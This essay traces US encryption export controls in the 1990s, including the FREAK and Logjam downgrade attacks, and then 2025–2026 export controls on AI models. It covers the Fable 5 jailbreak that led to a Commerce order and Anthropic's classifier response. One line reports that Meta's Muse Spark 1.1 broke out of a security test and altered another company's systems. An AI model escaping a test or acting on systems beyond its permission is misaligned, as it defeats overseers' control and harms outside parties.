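The industry had a better argument that did not depend on adding up sales. Once a company has installed a document-sharing system, switching to another is expensive, so companies often keep the first good one they buy. The makers of Lotus Notes, one such system, found that once about 200 people in a company used it, it usually spread to the whole company. If foreign firms won such customers while the controls lasted, relaxing the controls later would not bring them back.

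The President's Export Council subcommittee reported in September 1998, in findings reprinted by Hoffman and colleagues, that Brokat, a German supplier of encryption to banks, had built on its early success and was selling other software for electronic commerce. Encryption now brought in a tenth of its revenue or less. Brokat had grown from almost nothing to 250 employees in four years and had enough American customers to need a 20-person office in the United States.

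The controls were also giving work to foreign cryptographers. To offer customers a complete product, American companies were encouraging partners abroad to add the encryption, which the subcommittee called highly risky under American law but not unlawful in itself. Companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had gained skills and business from this arrangement. Some European governments and security firms were also falsely telling customers that every American encryption product had a back door for the US government, a claim that the administration's campaign for key recovery had made easy to believe.

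The subcommittee included people from industry, and one successful German company does not establish a trend. But the subcommittee was more careful than the lobbyists, accepting that factors besides export controls also slowed sales of security products and that a count of foreign products was a poor measure of harm. Its evidence supports the claim that foreign firms had strengthened their position in at least one market, but not a total of $95 billion.

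The exact total may not have mattered much in Washington. Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" when the industry said that foreigners would refuse products with key escrow. He added that the NSA could not credibly contradict the firms because nobody relied on it for market studies. Jim Dempsey, who worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology and opposed key escrow, likewise said that the argument became "an almost immovable object" whether or not it was true.

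### Export-grade keys in 2015

One cost appeared only after the dispute over export controls had ended. The 1992 agreement on mass-market software had limited public keys to 512 bits, and the web's encryption protocol, now called TLS, included options with keys of that size. Hardly anyone needed these options after 2000, but many servers continued to accept them.

A browser and a server have to agree on a method before they can encrypt anything. The browser sends a list of the methods it supports, and the server chooses one. Anyone who controls the network between them can interfere with these messages, so a connection may be only as safe as the weakest method both sides will accept. An attack that pushes them towards a weak method is called a downgrade attack.

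In March 2015 researchers announced one that they named FREAK, for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". (RSA is a common public-key method.) *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015), a study of an Australian online election, explains how it works:

1. The browser asks the server for ordinary RSA encryption. The attacker intercepts the request and asks for export-grade RSA instead.
2. The server, which still supports the old option, sends back a temporary 512-bit key.
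3. The browser never asked for a weak key and should refuse it. Because of a mistake in several widely used programs, it accepts.
4. The attacker factors the key, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. That reveals the private key, and the attacker can then read the connection and change what passes over it.

By 2015 the factoring took only hours. Kehl and colleagues quote an estimate that the flaw had exposed traffic between Apple or Android devices and "hundreds of thousands or millions of websites".

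The Australian election, in New South Wales, opened less than two weeks after the announcement. The voting system relied partly on an outside server that ran Piwik, a tool for counting visitors, and still accepted export-grade keys 15 years after the United States had dropped the rule behind them. An attacker on a voter's network could have used that weakness to compromise the voting system and interfere with votes.

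A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It used the export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over an open line (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019). FREAK needed a faulty browser (*What's in a Downgrade?*, 2018), but Logjam exploited a weakness in the protocol. According to *The problem of popular primes* (2016), even TLS 1.2, then the newest version, was vulnerable.

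Diffie-Hellman uses a large prime number that does not have to be secret, and many servers used the same one. Most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime. The Logjam team did this work once for the most common 512-bit prime, and could then break into individual connections as they happened. The attack worked against 80 per cent of the servers that still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman, but a much smaller share of all websites.

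Kehl and colleagues call both flaws a direct result of splitting encryption into domestic and export versions. That split explains why the weak options existed, but no law required anyone to keep them after 2000, and engineers could have removed them at any time in the next 15 years. They had little reason to, because an unused option causes no visible trouble and removing it might cut off somebody's old browser. An announcement was enough to end the rule, but the weak options remained on each server until whoever ran it removed them. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how websites are adopting newer encryption, still checked each domain for export-grade RSA and Diffie-Hellman.

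### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton signed an order moving control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *The Encryption Debate* describes the order as permitting strong encryption if the producer arranged for key recovery. According to Jarvis and Martin, firms that promised key recovery received 56-bit licences that lasted only six months at a time, and a firm that made too little progress could lose its licence.

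Software firms had wanted the move to the Commerce Department for years, but routine licences became slower after it, according to the subcommittee's findings in Hoffman and colleagues. In 1995 the State Department approved routine applications in less than a week on average. At Commerce, the FBI and the NSA each had 30 days to review an application, and either could extend that by voting no. Reviews often took 90 days. German licences could take just as long, but German firms knew that approval would come, so they could promise delivery before they had it. American firms could not safely do that, and some lost the chance to bid because foreign buyers allowed only 30 days for proposals. Commerce handled difficult cases better, usually forcing a decision within months, whereas the State Department could delay one without explanation.

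In July 1998 the administration agreed to let banks and other financial institutions in 45 countries, almost 70 per cent of such institutions worldwide, buy strong American encryption. On 16 September Vice President Gore announced that American companies would now be able to use encryption "of unlimited strength when communicating between most countries" (USIS Washington File, *Transcript*, 1998). Insurance and medical companies also gained access to stronger products. Firms could export 56-bit products to most customers after a single review, without a plan for key recovery.

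The 56-bit concession came two months after EFF's DES Cracker succeeded. The subcommittee observed that the machine had "entirely discredited" DES for protecting valuable secrets, and that freeing DES for export would do little to help American firms compete in the market for serious security. Other governments had relaxed their controls sooner. Canada had already freed 56-bit products more or less unconditionally, and Britain apparently had too. By 1996, Germany was approving DES exports to almost any country.

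The United States tried to narrow these differences through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 1998 the members agreed to a US proposal to stop controlling encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, and set a limit of 64 bits for mass-market software. American officials could present the agreement as a common standard, but the arrangement could not make its members apply it strictly. Elwell describes the arrangement as much looser than the Cold War system it replaced, with wide differences between what the United States and its allies controlled.

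By 1999 Congress was close to acting on its own. A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, had sponsored the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have removed most of the controls. In August the President's Export Council subcommittee recommended freeing mass-market products with keys of up to 128 bits. On 16 September the White House went further and announced that it would allow exports of retail encryption with keys of any length. Kehl and colleagues report that the decision surprised the campaigners who had been demanding it. According to The New York Times, the White House had overruled the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

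The rule that followed in January 2000 kept some supervision. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) lists a technical review of each product before its first sale abroad, reports after export, and government review of sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* adds that exports to countries the United States listed as supporters of terrorism remained banned. Exporters of published source code only had to notify the Commerce Department.

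The government has since reduced these duties but not abolished them. Under a 2021 amendment, people who publish source code no longer have to send the notice unless the code uses non-standard encryption. Makers of many commercial products must still send the Commerce Department a yearly list of what they export, and the department must still review some products before they are exported. These rules let the government learn what firms are selling, which was one of the two purposes officials gave for the controls. The government no longer tries to delay the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users.

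### Why the government gave way

Jarvis and Martin's study is the fullest attempt to explain the change. They asked 55 people for interviews and list 11 whom they interviewed in early 2021. The group included former officials from the White House, the Commerce Department and the NSA, along with campaigners, cryptographers and people from the software industry. Jarvis and Martin first asked each person an open question about what had ended key escrow, then asked about industry, private cryptographers and the court cases in turn.

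Most of them gave the greatest weight to industry, especially its fear of losing foreign markets. Bruce McConnell, of the administration's encryption committee, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He recalled that by late 1997 people in government were asking why they were holding back American companies when strong encryption was already spreading. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department agreed that industry's resistance was important, but did not think there was a single cause. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security remembered arguing industry's case to Clinton at a fundraising event in 1997. He recalled Clinton replying that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution.

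The interviews gave less support to the other explanations. Dorothy Denning thought PGP had made no difference, because so few people used it. None of the interviewees singled out the flaw Matt Blaze had found in Clipper. Dempsey thought the cryptographers' 1997 report on key recovery had stopped officials from saying "trust us", but Jarvis and Martin suspect that most policymakers would have accepted some technical risk in return for access. McConnell said his committee never treated the court cases as relevant to escrow policy in the papers it sent to the President.

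Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and did not see industry as "a big influencer". He thought the court rulings, with public anger over privacy behind them, mattered most and had brought the policy "to its knees". Marc Rotenberg, the privacy campaigner, also thought the rulings had mattered. Jarvis and Martin question whether George could have seen the lobbying from his part of the NSA, which worked on protecting information. That is a fair doubt, but several of the people who credited industry had been outside government.

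Baker thought that privacy groups and academics could not have won by themselves, but that they were formidable together with Silicon Valley. He says Microsoft lobbied mostly through trade associations and also supported the civil liberties groups. If so, industry and the campaigners may not have been separate camps at the time, which would make it hard to say which of them won the argument.

The study has several weaknesses. Four-fifths of the people approached did not take part, and nobody from Microsoft or the FBI did. Those who took part were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier. Jarvis and Martin warn that former officials may be unable to discuss classified matters, and that people on both sides may want to defend their records. Their legal history also includes the doubtful 1996 injunction in Peter Junger's case.

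A larger difficulty is that Jarvis and Martin asked why key escrow ended, and they date its end to about 1997. The export controls lasted more than two years longer. Baker had left the NSA in 1994 and McConnell left the encryption committee in 1997, so neither still held those posts when the White House allowed the export of encryption with keys of any length in 1999. By then DES had been broken and most of the House had sponsored the SAFE Act, and the appeals court had not yet withdrawn its ruling for Daniel Bernstein. George's explanation therefore fits 1999 rather better than 1997, though the timing alone does not prove it.

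The order in which the government relaxed the rules is better evidence, because it shows whose complaints officials answered first. Banks came first, then insurers, medical companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. These were the customers American vendors most wanted to keep. In August 1999 the President's Export Council subcommittee complained that the recent changes had neglected individuals. Both the order and the neglect of individuals are what one would expect if commercial pressure was the main reason for the changes. The exemption for published source code is harder to explain by commercial pressure, because it came last, helped people who often had nothing to sell, and removed most of the licensing requirements that Bernstein and Junger were still challenging in court.

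## Export controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department added AI model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time in January 2025, twenty-five years after it lifted export controls on published encryption code. It abandoned the rule four months later, before any company had to comply. In June 2026, it sent one company a private letter that stopped foreigners from using two hosted models, a kind of access that the 2025 rule had deliberately left unrestricted.

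### The 2025 rule on model weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, tightened export controls on advanced chips and added a control on model weights. Officials reasoned that a hostile government could not use a model if it obtained only the architecture or supporting code, because a model without its trained weights produces meaningless output. The new control therefore covered only weights, not agent code.

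The rule applied to a model if its developer had kept the weights private and had used at least 10²⁶ operations, or steps of arithmetic, to train it. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, one chip would take about 3,200 years to do this, and 10,000 chips would take about four months. Officials thought the number of operations was a reasonable proxy for what a model could do, and promised to consider better measures if any appeared. They left smaller models alone because controls would have achieved nothing, since companies already stored the weights of such models all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

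Above the threshold, a developer needed a licence to send weights to any country. The bureau would normally refuse unless the destination was on a short list of allies. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) counts 18 countries on the list, including Japan, Germany and Britain. Companies headquartered in those countries could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. Officials justified the strictness by pointing out that anyone can copy weights with basic computer equipment, so a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. The rule also reached weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

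Published weights were exempt because officials judged that "for now" the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks. They knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and thought the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. Open weights also let small research groups test models for safety, and let small companies build products, such as translation tools, that the large developers lacked the expertise to make. The bureau said it would keep watching the risks. The exemption was based on a judgement about the models of early 2025, which might not hold for later ones.

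The exemption also covered closed models less capable than the best published one, because nobody has a reason to steal weights when they can download better ones. Each improvement in open-weight models would therefore have released some closed models from the licence requirement.

Users could retrain a published model without bringing it under export controls if they used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever was higher. For example, if matching the best published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a user could retrain with up to 5 × 10²⁵.

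The bureau put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. It wanted foreigners to benefit from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law firm Steptoe reported that the bureau would not enforce the rule while it finished rescinding it and worked on a replacement. Legal writers still described the rule's status differently in 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*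 (2026) mentions only a policy of not enforcing it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. A week earlier the President had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government advanced models up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

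Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as people such as a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, gave no reason for the restriction and set no end date.

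This was an "is informed" letter, which the bureau uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for something that did not previously require one. Just Security notes that the department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned particular customers, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

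Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so that night it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that the shutdown might also have served a political purpose, but the inability to check nationality is enough to explain it. HSF Kramer later noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality.

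#### The government's reason

Officials explained their reasons only gradually. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, which is a way to get past the model's safeguards. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a telephone call had prompted the letter and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, was responsible for such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them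 to. His answers show who made the decision, but not why this jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify it.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the model had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it argued that recalling models over such narrow failures "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process.

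*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one case in which Fable 5 wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, the order did not keep this capability from anyone.

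Officials could still reasonably worry about the next jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using those abilities. But by the end of June, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

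### Trusted partners and the end of the order

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Mayer Brown describes the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported.

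On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, while approved organisations kept access to Mythos 5.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and passed blocked requests to an older model. It also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. According to DW, Lutnick linked the lifting of the order to undertakings by the company. Anthropic announced four:

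- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before release.
- It would investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, report them to the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

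Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first of these. A published scale would have given both sides something definite to argue about in June.

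Only one company made the undertakings, and they do not bind its competitors. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June executive order. That makes it much harder for companies to refuse the government's voluntary review.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

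The 2025 rule and the 2026 order both relied on export law, but they controlled different things.

| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models above the training threshold, unless weaker than the best open one | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Sending weights abroad | Licence required, with exceptions for allies | Licence required |
| Foreigners using a hosted model | No new restrictions | Licence required |
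| Form | Published regulation with reasons | Private letter without reasons |
| Period in force | Ended before companies had to comply | 12 to 30 June 2026 |

When someone in Toronto uses a model on a server in Virginia, the question and answer cross the border, but the weights stay on the server. Reddie describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. Like the arms rules of the 1990s, the Export Administration Regulations cover disclosures inside the United States as well as shipments abroad. They treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export". For the order to cover ordinary users under either definition, the government would have to show that answering a question transfers the model or its technology.

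The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that it does not, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In 2016 the bureau stated that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Mayer Brown also points to three advisory opinions on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau concluded that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

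Mayer Brown also argues that Congress would not be considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the bureau regulate remote use, if the bureau already had that power. This is weaker evidence than the opinions, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

The government's best answer involves distillation, or training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. If answers let a competitor reproduce a model's abilities, providing them begins to resemble handing over the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This reply works well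 for someone who asks a model to fix a spreadsheet, but it is less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of carefully chosen questions. A limit on bulk querying would deal with that laboratory without cutting off everyone else.

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who argued against a general right to distribute weights, has suggested another theory, that a particular answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make something already on the control list. The company plainly releases that answer to the user. This theory could justify controls on some answers, such as those about weapons. It fits the June letter poorly, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

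The letter cited two legal powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about such exports, but found no precedent for using this power against every foreigner in the world. The order had a stronger legal basis where it covered Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since seeing the weights probably counts as a release.

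Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether access is an export.

### How the exemption for published material applies

The regulations do not cover most technology and software that is "published", which broadly means available to the public without limits on passing it on. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion because its software was so widely used. That seems doubtful for a hosted model like Fable 5, because the hundreds of millions of people who could use it could not download a copy and pass it on.

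The exemption fits open-weight models much better. Awkwardly, this means a developer may need a licence if it keeps its weights private and monitors its users, but not if it publishes the weights. The usual justification is that, as Reddie notes, nobody can contain weights once the developer has published them.

That justification does not apply before the weights are released. The 2025 rule let developers publish without a licence, but the bureau no longer enforces it. Officials might therefore send an "is informed" letter to a developer that is about to publish. Such a letter would test both the exemption and the free-speech claims that publishers of source code made in the 1990s.

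### The American debate over open weights

By the summer of 2026, American startups and larger companies were using capable Chinese open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on these models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against the idea. Export controls would have been an odd way to keep Chinese models out of the United States, because they govern what leaves the country. The government has separate powers over foreign information technology, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay describes those powers as designed for imports.

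The campaigners won more than they had asked for. According to Tech Brew, people familiar with the government's voluntary review told reporters in August that it covered only closed models. Forkast reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, though officials have indicated that this could change as the technology advances.

MacCarthy thinks banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that the review should include them. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that broke out of a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason why that should exempt it from the testing that version 1.1 would get. Critics answer that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. That is a reason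 to test the model without its safeguards rather than to skip testing.

A review has little effect if developers can release models that fail it. MacCarthy would ban those models and enforce the ban through the platforms that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that run the models. The journalist Tony Peng objects that people around the world copy published weights within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. Both men are partly right. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so many users depend on a cloud company that a government can regulate. But American law cannot easily reach a foreign cloud company, and smaller models need much less hardware. MacCarthy acknowledges the problem of foreign companies and proposes cooperation with China.

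### China's draft controls

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop its developers from publishing weights, but it had chosen not to. Open releases won Chinese companies attention and goodwill abroad, and they suited developers without enough chips to serve every customer themselves. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

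On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Under the proposal, as described in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), published by AsiaOne, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt. The ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable and said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

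The exemption covers models that developers have already published. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, so a laboratory planning to publish a restricted model would apparently still have to apply first. That would give the government a chance to stop a release before anyone could copy the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect. The draft also goes further than the 2025 American rule by naming agents. How much ordinary agent code it would cover depends on the final definitions and on how much of that code is already public.

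### Chips and bills in Congress

The United States has meanwhile tightened its controls on the computing power behind Chinese models. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, the government does not have to prove that renting computing time to a foreigner is an export.

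The rule could slow the release of new open-weight models without restricting anything already published. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such chips, according to unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times*. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

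Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *Reason* magazine argued in November that the list of traits would make some existing AI illegal. The exemption for published material would be no defence, because it applies only to export law and the bill would prohibit the systems themselves. An open-weight model with the listed traits would presumably be as illegal as a closed one.

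In November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI. Agents can do much of this work because it involves writing code and running experiments, so the ban could affect agent developers more directly than any of the export rules. Legislators would have to decide whether the ban covered only the person who runs such a system or also the programmer who published the agent code.

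## Whether the encryption case carries over to open weights and agent code

Some of the people who fought over encryption in the 1990s are now arguing about AI. EFF, which built the DES Cracker, opposed the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under Clinton, listed encryption among the order's precedents. How good a precedent it is depends on whether a government wants to restrict a short program, a file of several hundred gigabytes, or a service running in somebody else's data centre.

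### The argument that history is repeating itself

EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption did. It also argues that the June order took a useful tool from the public without making anyone safer, because other models could already find and exploit flaws in software and competitors were closing whatever gap remained. It cites an open letter in which security experts complained that developers could no longer use the best models to repair their software before attackers exploited it with models nearly as good. But EFF concedes that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", as long as the rules are rational and evenhanded, so its free-speech argument does not rule out all regulation.

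In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) base their case on the market's reaction. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. The advertising may well have been a response to the order, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train. Its release shows that a substitute was already in development, much as DES was already on sale abroad when Congress held hearings about it in 1993.

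Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to three years of controls on advanced chips, during which Chinese models drew closer to American ones. They think the controls may have sped this up by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. That is possible, but the gap might have closed even faster if those companies had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. Moonshot expects its releases to slow if it loses access to Nvidia's chips.

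An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model from scratch, so they will adapt open ones. Shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would send these users to Chinese models. Software firms made the same argument about encryption in the 1990s. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. This industry opposition may be the closest resemblance between the two disputes, since most of the officials and campaigners whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed gave industry the most credit for ending key escrow.

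### The argument for acting before publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the places everyone has to pass through.

The encryption case supports this view better than campaigners usually admit. According to Stewart Baker, the NSA could tolerate amateurs writing encryption, but not large vendors doing so. Nobody trains a leading AI model at home, so the companies a government would need to watch are few, large and easy to find. They also depend on scarce equipment. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

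Customs agents did not start asking about PGP until it had spread across the internet. With an AI model, officials who know about a planned release can still stop it while the weights are on a limited number of the laboratory's own machines. After publication, they have weaker points of control, such as the cloud companies that rent out enough hardware to run a large model.

The chokepoints restrict access only partly. By late 2026, Chinese companies were only about three months behind in general ability, with roughly a seventh of the American share of computing power plus whatever they could rent abroad. Even a well-timed control on American laboratories does not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing.

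In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the think tank CSIS, Reinsch says he thinks both sides are wrong. He says that controlling too much deprives companies of the revenue they need to develop their next products and drives foreign customers to substitutes, which may be inferior but are "better than nothing". He gives encryption, night vision equipment and communications satellites as earlier examples. But he thinks that if American companies sell AI everywhere, some of it will end up in China and Russia, through carelessness or crime. Such leaks did less damage when the United States had no hostile rival close behind it. He also distrusts technical safeguards, because no fix is permanent, and falls back on advising the United States to "run faster".

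Developing AI faster is a reasonable response to Chinese competition, but it does little about misuse. If open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, faster progress by American laboratories also means that anyone will be able to download a model that is good at breaking into computers sooner.

### Four things a government might restrict

The table compares encryption source code in the 1990s with the three kinds of AI software. The entries for AI are approximate and describe late 2026.

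| | Encryption source code | Agent code | Open weights | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to create | Months of one programmer's time | Days to months of one programmer's time | Millions of dollars or more for a leading model | The same or more |
| Number of makers | Hundreds of products from 35 foreign countries | Thousands of programmers | Perhaps a dozen companies near the top | A handful near the top |
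| Size and ease of copying | Fits on a floppy disk or in a book | As small and easy to copy | Hundreds of gigabytes, copied in hours | Users never receive a copy |
| Computing power needed to run | A home computer | A home computer, plus access to a model | Several AI chips for a large model | The owner's data centre |
| Foreign substitutes | Many, of uneven quality | Anyone can write one | Chinese models, which lead the field | Chinese open models, a few months behind |
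| Can the maker reverse a release? | No | No | No | Yes, by turning the model off |

#### Downloading a trillion numbers

The weights of a large model are an awkward size. They are too big for a floppy disk or a book, but not big enough to stop anyone from copying them. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and that its publisher stores each one in 4 bits:

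- 1 trillion × 4 bits = 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes.
- At 1 gigabit a second, a fast home connection, 4 trillion bits take 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

Real models can be larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Stored in the same way, it would take up 1.5 terabytes and take three hours and 20 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. That is slower than downloading PGP, but it wouldn't stop anyone who wants the model.

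Running the model is harder. The computer has to keep all 500 gigabytes in fast memory, which takes at least seven AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $25,000 each, seven chips cost $175,000, not including the rest of the machine. Designing a model to do less arithmetic doesn't reduce the memory it needs. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, or about 3.5 per cent, for each token (a word or part of a word), according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But the next token may need different parameters, so all of them have to stay in memory.

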